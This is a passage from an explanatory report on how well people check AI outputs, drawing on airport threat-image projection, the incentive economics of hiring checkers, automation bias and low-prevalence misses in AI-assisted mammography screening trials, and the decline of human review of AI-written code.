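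Decisions about someone's job need better evidence, and Buser and colleagues cite recommendations that at least 80%, and ideally more than 90%, of the variation should be real. By the formula they use, reaching 80% would take about 170 planted threats, or roughly 6,000 bags, and reaching 90% would take about 390 planted threats, or roughly 13,000 bags.

The scores also predicted how well screeners detected real objects. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to carry prohibited items through security, and screeners with higher scores were more likely to catch the items. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

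This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people check. It is weaker evidence that they make people check better, because every screener in the study saw planted threats, with no comparison group. Planted threats might help by giving screeners feedback and by countering the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare.

Airports have also had trouble making planted threats look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport and judged 34% unrealistic in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the software had added the threat to loose items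 in a tray, but only 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

A screener who learns to recognise these signs could score well by looking for them instead of for weapons, so this airport's average score of 88% may overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. Screeners can also raise their scores by pressing the button more often, because the score counts only catches. Some systems for checked luggage can measure false alarms too, because they insert complete images of bags, including harmless ones.

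### A less reliable AI, or no checker

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm that does not use planted errors may rationally delay adopting a better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or use the AI without human checking and accept occasional failures.

The table shows when each choice makes sense if an escaped error costs the firm 500 dollars. The firm pays for correct outputs, and each check still takes effort worth 1 dollar.

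| AI error rate | Pay per item to keep a worker checking | Expected loss per item if nobody checks | Cheaper choice | Escaped errors per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 dollars | 50 dollars | Hire a checker | 0 |
| 5% | 20 dollars | 25 dollars | Hire a checker | 0 |
| 4% | 25 dollars | 20 dollars | Use the AI alone | 40 |
| 2% | 50 dollars | 10 dollars | Use the AI alone | 20 |
| 1% | 100 dollars | 5 dollars | Use the AI alone | 10 |

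The firm spends or loses 10 dollars per item at an error rate of 10%, and 20 dollars at 4%. If it already has the AI with the 10% error rate, it should turn down the one with the 4% rate, even if the upgrade is free. An upgrade benefits the firm only if it lowers the error rate to below 2%.

By the basic rule, a 1-dollar check that prevents a 500-dollar loss is worth making until the error rate falls to 0.2%. But the firm stops paying for checks at about 4.5%, because it has to pay the worker a rent on top of compensation for the effort. Between those rates, checks would save more than they cost, but nobody makes them. If the firm planted errors that workers couldn't tell from real ones, it would keep its checker until the error rate was close to 0.2%.

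Some experimental evidence supports the case for a less reliable AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on their maths ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received advice from an AI after reading how accurate it was. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

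| Recruiter's AI | Average time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Almost always right | 19 seconds | 85% |

The recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which is strong evidence that the weaker AI led to more work. The evidence that it led to better decisions is much weaker. The difference of one percentage point could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52), though a measure that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence showed a larger gap, with *p* between 0.05 and 0.06.

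Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done better without the recruiters, who overruled it often enough to bring accuracy down to 74%. For this task, the sensible choice was to use the better AI without the recruiters. Collins also notes that the instructions said one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have influenced the recruiters more than the percentages did.

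The results only partly fit Dell'Acqua's explanation. In the model behind the experiment, a person can either make the effort to find the right answer for certain or just follow the AI. People follow the AI when its advice makes them sure enough, so a more accurate AI can lead to more mistakes. By this reasoning, recruiters with no AI should have worked hardest, but they spent 10 seconds less per application than those with the 75% AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI may have spent some of the extra time deciding whether to believe it.

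### An AI with predictable weak spots

Both the firm and the worker gain if they know where the AI tends to go wrong. Suppose an AI makes errors in 1% of items, and everyone can identify in advance a tenth of the items that contains all the errors. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a bonus of 10 dollars per item is enough to keep a worker checking there. Nobody needs to check the rest. The firm pays an average of 1 dollar per item, compared with 100 dollars if the same errors could be anywhere.

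Pay falls to a hundredth because the worker checks a tenth as many items and needs a tenth of the bonus on each. Wharton similarly advises firms to choose an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over one that is equally reliable at everything.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested bonuses aimed at an AI's weak spots. They use a simple model to explain why people accept an AI's answer too readily. Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one pays nothing, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny. A rational person will then accept the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right is at least 17 percentage points higher than the AI's.

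In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the task themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they solved the task themselves. The last group earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence available only when the AI had low confidence.

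| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. Only the targeted bonus raised overall accuracy, mostly on images where people usually do better than the AI. Holstein and colleagues report these differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but they are small compared with the variation between people. With 60 people per group, even the seven-point gain could plausibly be due to chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They gave about 15 correct answers each (accuracy multiplied by images completed), compared with 16 in the group with no bonus.

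Some people collected the bonus without doing the work, by choosing to solve the task themselves and then entering the answer the AI had just shown them. People in the fixed-bonus group entered the AI's answer in this way 45% of the time, compared with 32% in the targeted group and 17% in the group with no bonus. Some will have honestly agreed with the AI, but several said they did it for the money. Copying the AI would not earn a bonus for a planted error, because the AI's answer there is wrong.

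A firm can also use the AI's confidence to decide which items people see. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident, and the best policy was to automate those cases and leave the others to people. Where the AI's confidence is unreliable, the firm depends on workers who know from experience which tasks the AI handles well. Cachon regards knowing this as a separate skill from reviewing or correcting the AI's work.

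Either approach misses errors in items where nobody expects them. If one error in ten fell outside the tenth of items that the worker checks, one item in 1,000 would still contain a missed error. At a loss of 500 dollars each, these errors would cost the firm an average of 50 cents per item. Paying someone to look for them would cost more. Only one in 900 of the unchecked items contains an error, so the bonus would have to be 900 dollars for each error found.

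## What does radiology show about checking for rare errors?

Pay and penalties can give a checker a reason to look, but even a careful checker can miss an error. An employer who finds an error in a checked brief usually cannot tell whether the checker looked and missed it or never looked. Radiology researchers often can tell, because they can time each reading, track readers' eyes, and re-examine the earlier scans of women later found to have cancer. In the earlier models, a checker who doesn't look has chosen a short checking time, which better incentives should lengthen, while one who looks but misses the error has a low catch probability, which incentives may do little to raise.

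Cancer is rare among women screened for breast cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. A scan that shows cancer is like an AI output that contains an error, and a radiologist may read hundreds of images a week without seeing a cancer.

### Why people miss rare things

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, and varied how often the images contained one. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Many later experiments have replicated this low-prevalence effect.

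In the models described so far, the catch probability depends only on the check. If it also falls as errors become rarer, improving the AI reduces escaped errors by less than those models predict. The table applies the 2005 results to 1,000 AI outputs.

| AI error rate | Errors that checkers miss | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs | Escaped errors if checkers always missed 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 | 35 |
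| 10% | 16% | 16 | 7 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 0.7 |

When the error rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the number of errors that escape checking falls only about fivefold. Each check is also less worthwhile when the checker is less likely to catch an error. In the half-hour check example, the stopping rate rises from 1.25% to 1.43% if the analyst catches 70% of errors instead of 80%.

Unusual kinds of error may be even harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

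In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, and at least one of the six found each of the other eight.

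The later session also differed from the clinic in that it was plainly a test, with no patients waiting for results. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference should, if anything, have made radiologists more careful in the clinic. An experiment without this difference would be very hard to run, because radiologists would notice if half their patients had cancer.

Not every study has found that rarity makes people worse at detection. In a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, cited by Evans and colleagues, prevalence did not affect how well readers could separate scans with disease from scans without it. But when Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. The readers may have seen just as much when disease was rare but needed stronger evidence before reporting it.

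That can be a sensible response. Suppose missing a cancer is *M* times as bad as a false alarm, and *q* is the share of scans that show cancer. The evidence in a scan can be measured by how many times likelier its appearance would be with cancer than without. A reader should report cancer when this number is greater than

(1 − *q*) / (*q* × *M*)

The threshold is 1 / *M* when half the scans show cancer and 99 / *M* when one in a hundred does. A reader who applies this rule will miss more of the cancers and raise fewer false alarms when cancer is rare. A heavier penalty for missed cancers can reduce these misses because it raises *M* and lowers the threshold, but the reader then recalls more healthy women for tests.

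A stricter threshold may not fully explain the results in the clinic. Under the simplest textbook model of detection, a change in threshold that raised misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%. False alarms fell only to 20%, which suggests that the radiologists also became worse at telling abnormal scans from healthy ones. But the evidence is weak, because the difference between 10% and 20% is only five of the 50 healthy scans.

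Other researchers blame haste or inattention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who seldom see a target get into the habit of answering quickly, but can catch many of their mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches for rare and common targets among 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

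The effect is difficult to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but that prevalence influenced the search more strongly than reward did.

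### When an AI gives wrong advice

A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI has to notice the AI's errors as well as the cancers. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested what happens when the AI's advice is wrong. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

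| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's advice was wrong. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment did not test the radiologists without the AI. Some of the gap could therefore reflect harder scans, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, which would make the problem partly one of incentives.

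In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (about ten) without the AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the cancers the AI had missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, concludes in the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the AI made readers search less. That may partly explain why detection nearly halved, but a 6% fall in the rate of fixations seems too small to be the full explanation. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers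 and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them strongly.

Readers took longer when the AI marked more areas, with a median of 25 seconds when it marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers still overrode some of the AI's mistakes. When it wrongly marked a healthy scan, they correctly cleared the scan 39% of the time, up from 21% without the AI.

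Experiments like this deliberately include many AI errors, so they cannot show whether readers trust the AI too much overall. Anyone who gives weight to a usually reliable adviser will do worse when the adviser is wrong. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and its failure to flag them lowers readers' detection of those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the British study. Readers would still find more cancers in total if the AI raised detection of the other 90% by more than 3.6 points. An earlier eye-tracking study (described in RSNA, 2025) found that AI support made readers more accurate and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas, so looking at less of an image can be an efficient use of attention.

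Some radiologists give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the chance of disease in chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. A panel of five specialists provided the right answers. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, closing about 18% of the average gap. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when the AI was unsure.

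Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion. They found that the radiologists gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated the two as independent although both were based on the same X-ray. As a result, most cases were best left entirely to the radiologist or entirely to the AI.

These mistakes do not seem to come from a lack of effort. Radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, and the AI slowed them by about 4%. The researchers offered some of them a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the AI's effects did not differ significantly in that group. But the AI gave probabilities and the diseases were fairly common, so the experiment provides little evidence about a radiologist who sees one cancer in several hundred scans.

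The 2026 studies also differ on how often readers follow bad advice. In a Milan experiment summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, well below what the 2023 results suggest. A single figure for automation bias would be misleading because the bias depends on how often the AI errs, how it presents its advice, and whether readers commit to an opinion first.

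### One reader or two

Most organised screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

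The German study PRAIM kept two readers for every scan. Radiologists at 12 sites could choose to use software that tagged some scans as normal and left the rest to their judgement. If a radiologist was about to clear a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of MASAI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports those of PRAIM.

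| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 | About 2 | About 2 |

In MASAI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Recalls rose slightly, but the increase could be chance.

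The closest thing to a count of missed errors is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

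Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it. These percentages are the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so they rise when screening finds more cancers even if no fewer appear later. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but, by ecancer's counts, only 11 fewer afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so, apart from chance, the other 65 would have been found even later or would never have caused harm. Early treatment may help women with the first kind of cancer, but women with the second kind are treated unnecessarily.

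MASAI tested the whole system at once, with no group in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help. It therefore can't show whether dropping the second reader caused radiologists to miss some cancers while the AI's marks helped them find others. In Norwegian data, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave 87% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans for the rest, about one in eight.

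PRAIM gives some idea of what the AI's alerts add. Radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 scans they had been about to clear. They changed their minds on 1,077 and found 204 cancers among those. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had formed an opinion, so it could not influence the first look. Pesapane similarly advises trainees to read a scan before opening the AI's output.

PRAIM's comparison between groups is less reliable than MASAI's because radiologists decided when to use the AI. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this using several methods and found similar results. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous.

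Recent British studies also find that AI detects more cancers, sometimes with more false alarms. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, routine screening of 10,889 women found 106 cancers, and AI support led to 11 more. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI with the first human reader. The AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with the reader's 5.5%.

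### Why double reading has lasted

Fewer than one scan in 100 shows cancer, yet radiologists in these programmes have kept reading every scan twice. The models in earlier sections suggest that people free to choose would stop, at least if they bore the cost of the second reading and little of the loss from a missed cancer. But in Germany, a binding national guideline requires two independent readings, and the programme pays for them. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, later give the programme some idea of how many cancers it missed. Fear of lawsuits may also encourage double reading.

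The rule that two people must read each scan can't guarantee that they read it carefully. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, despite double reading. A reader who knows that a colleague will see the same scan also has a reason to put in less effort. The German procedure partly guards against this, since each reader reports independently and the scan goes to a conference if either finds something suspicious.

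The number of readings in PRAIM was fixed, but radiologists could choose how long to spend on each one. They spent longest on the scans most likely to show cancer, much as the search models predict. The median reading took 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for scans without a tag, and 99 seconds for scans with an alert.

Cancers diagnosed later are also an imperfect measure of what readers missed, because some interval cancers grew after the screening and no reader could have found them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and 31% showed visible signs. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases, reviewers judged that 17%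 were clear misses, 41% had shown no sign, and the rest had shown slight signs.

If a radiologist reads 10,000 women's scans a year, about 18 of the women would develop an interval cancer before their next screening, at the rate in MASAI's group without AI. At the Swiss rate, five or six of those cancers would have been visible on the scans. That is too few to tell a careful reader from a slightly careless one within a year or two, though a national programme can learn a good deal from such cases. Planted cases would give faster feedback, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved.

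The rule is therefore a good explanation of why the second reading has survived, but another is possible. A missed cancer does so much harm that a second reading may be worth its cost, and programmes would then choose it even without the rule. Comparing similar programmes with and without the rule would help distinguish between these explanations.

Payment can also keep a check in use after its value has become doubtful. Pesapane gives the example of computer-aided detection, older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. American insurers paid for it and clinics adopted it widely, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit.

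Rules for checking also change when they become expensive to follow. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* says that a shortage of experienced radiologists has made double reading hard to sustain in several countries. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing AI in place of the second reader.

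### Scans that nobody reads

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested a breast cancer screening system in which no radiologist reads the scans that an AI rates as low risk, and two read the rest with the AI's help. The 31,301 women in the trial also had ordinary double reading, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same scans. The AI system cut radiologists' workload by more than 60% and found over 15% more cancers, but recalls rose by around 14%, as Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports.

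PRAIM shows how little radiologists find in scans that an AI tags as normal. The table covers the group that used the AI, with both readers assumed to take the average time measured for each kind of scan (39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for the others).

| | Scans tagged normal | Other scans |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 1,659 |
| Scans per cancer found | 7,745 | 64 |
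| Reading time per cancer found | 168 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Women recalled per cancer found | 95 | 6 |

Reading the normal scans is worthwhile only if finding one more cancer justifies 168 hours of specialists' time and recalling 94 women who turn out to be healthy. The basic rule given earlier leaves out false alarms, but they are a large part of the burden here. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these scans. Compared with screening without AI, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower. When radiologists read everything, detection was 17.6% higher. Skipping these scans therefore looks more like an efficient decision not to check than a collapse in scrutiny.

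A careful radiologist might have found more than the 20 cancers. In the group without AI, radiologists who could not see the tags found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had rated as normal, nearly twice the rate in the group with AI. The tags may have made radiologists less alert. But both groups sent about 5% of these scans to a conference, which suggests similar scrutiny, and the raw comparison doesn't adjust for who chose to use the AI. Both groups may also have missed some cancers, and PRAIM's published results do not yet include interval cancers.

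When cancer is rare, the number of cancers among cleared scans is much more informative than the percentage of scans cleared correctly. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes an American study in which an AI rated 68% of three-dimensional mammograms as low risk. Those ratings were right 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% for radiologists' negative readings. But in a population where four women in 1,000 have cancer, someone who declared every scan normal without looking would be right 99.6% of the time.

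Removing normal scans also makes cancer more common among the remaining scans, which might help radiologists see it. In PRAIM, cancer was detected in 0.6% of all scans and 1.6% of those not tagged normal. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe notes that removing half of the scans in a North American programme would raise prevalence only from 0.4% to 0.8%, and says it would be interesting to know whether radiologists behaved as if prevalence were much higher.

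A programme that stops reading the scans the AI tags as normal also loses its quickest way of noticing that the AI has become worse. This matters because vendors change their products. Vara, whose AI PRAIM used, updated its models three times during the study. Random checks would help very little. If radiologists had read only a random 5% of the scans tagged normal, they would have expected to find about one cancer in 20 months. Most of the evidence would have come from interval cancers, which can take years to appear.

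Testing an AI on old scans of known cancers is faster, since it can read thousands of them without taking up a radiologist's time. The Norwegian study tested two versions of the AI used in MASAI this way. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had not found, the share stayed at about 45%.

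## What does code review show about checking at high volume?

Someone other than the author usually reads a change before it becomes part of a shared program. The author submits the change as a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed. A reviewer can comment, ask for corrections or approve the change, and then somebody merges it into the program. If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert (undo) it. Services such as GitHub record these steps, so researchers can count reviews across thousands of projects.

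AI agents that write code give reviewers far more to read, whereas an AI that reads mammograms doesn't change how many women come for screening. Most software teams also set their own rules for review and can relax them when reviewers fall behind.

### Silent approvals before coding agents

Reviewers often approved changes without comment well before AI agents wrote much code. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, examined five large projects and found that 64.7% of pull requests had reviews without comments. Programmers often write "LGTM", short for "looks good to me", when they approve a change they have barely looked at.

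When the researchers examined reviews by hand, those without comments were superficial 3.5 times as often as those with comments. Most silent approvals could still have been careful. For example, if a tenth of the commented reviews were superficial, about a third of the silent ones were too. Authors also made more changes after a silent approval, so the reviewer had not seen the final version. But developers did not reopen the related problem reports significantly more often, so the study doesn't show that silent approvals let more errors through.

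Older studies link limited review to more problems later. McIntosh and colleagues, whose work Doğan summarises, found that changes in three open-source projects were more likely to have defects after release if few people had taken part in the review. Thompson and Wagner found fewer later problems in GitHub projects that reviewed more of their changes. Neither result proves that review prevented defects, because careful teams may both review more and write better code.

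### Changes with no second reader

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared changes that people wrote alone, changes that people wrote with an AI agent, and changes that an agent submitted from its own account, all from the same group of GitHub projects over the same period. The researchers also noted whether each human author had any code in the project before the project's first AI-assisted change. The table covers merged changes.

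| Author | Merged changes | No comment or review from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, with earlier code in the project | 59,646 | 15% | 2.3 days |
| Person alone, without earlier code | 80,396 | 23% | 3.7 days |
| Person with AI, with earlier code | 5,645 | 60% | 1.0 days |
| Person with AI, without earlier code | 13,618 | 87% | 0.2 days |
| AI agent's own account | 4,751 | 2% | 2.4 days |

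Overall, 79% of the merged changes that people wrote with AI had no feedback from anyone else, compared with 20% of those that people wrote alone. (The paper's abstract gives about 80% for AI-assisted authors without earlier code, but its detailed figures come to 87%.)

Projects evidently don't trust all AI code. People commented on or reviewed 98% of the merged changes from agents' own accounts, and projects rejected nearly half of those accounts' submissions. A likely explanation is that most AI-written changes get one human reader. If an agent submits the change, the person who asked for it appears in the record as a commenter, whereas if a person submits it, that person may have already read it, but nobody else does. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites supporting research in which people often steered or supervised an agent instead of independently reviewing its code.

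The contributors without earlier code could include employees whom a company hired after the project's first AI-assisted change, and who might have permission to merge their own work. Only 1,797 people wrote the roughly 24,000 AI-assisted changes, so a few prolific contributors could also account for much of the result. Gao and colleagues suspect that people gave the AI easier tasks, but did not test this.

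*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) uses the same collection of AI-written changes and reports that 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by AI agents. It also warns that maintainers, the people who look after a project, may read a change without leaving a record. It counts 5,350 changes with some human involvement, while Gao and colleagues' figures imply about 8,500 from agents' own accounts alone, so the two papers must define human review differently.

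Automatic tests, which many projects run on every change before merging it, can also replace human review. If the tests cover most of what a change could break, few errors remain for a reviewer to find, and the basic rule may favour skipping the review. Project size also matters, because a sole maintainer has no one else to ask for a review.

When people review AI-written code, they seem to review it at least as thoroughly as human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, it found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' changes faster than people's, although changes from four of the five agents drew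 more comments on average. Changes from OpenAI's Codex drew fewer comments than those from the other agents and merged fastest, so an average over all AI-written code depends on which tools the sample contains.

### A company that doubled its output

For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Studies of open-source projects, by contrast, compare different people's changes. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

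The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
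| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, even though the share of changes with comments nearly halved. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold, the largest proportional increase. The company used AI reviewers to compensate, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

Some of this decline was due to a management decision rather than neglect by reviewers. Late in the study, the company began sending certain changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues also consider the company unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on developers' AI spending, so other firms may have changed less.

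### Do more errors escape?

We can't answer this question from merge rates, because a project could merge every change without reviewing any. He and colleagues looked at what happened after merging and found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the company's code. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

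A moderate increase in errors could also be hard to detect. Suppose that for every 100 changes people review, they stop one that the team would otherwise have to revert. The share of changes without human review rose by 21 percentage points, which would then add about two reverts per 1,000 changes. A team that makes 10,000 changes in a month and normally reverts 2% of them would have 21 reverts on top of the usual 200, but chance alone often moves the count by 14. The count also misses some errors, because teams can fix a bad change with a new one instead of reverting it.

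Some errors take much longer than two weeks to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a bug that caused a Microsoft outage in November 2026. The company had introduced the bug in July, but it did no harm until a particular kind of load made servers lock up more than three months later. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff blames software that people wrote and reviewed in the traditional way. Such a delay would be just as much of a problem for anyone counting errors in AI-written code.

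Other problems may never show up as a revert or an outage. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for new functions that did the same job as functions already in a project. Duplicates make later mistakes more likely, because a programmer may fix one copy and overlook the other. For each pull request, the researchers measured how closely any new function resembled an existing one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

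The researchers also used a language model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments, and found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' changes than in comments on people's changes. They conclude that code that looks plausible may make reviewers less careful. But they measured duplication in only one project and emotions in many, and did not test whether reviewers overlooked the duplicates. The comments may instead contain less anger because reviewers have less reason to get angry at a machine.

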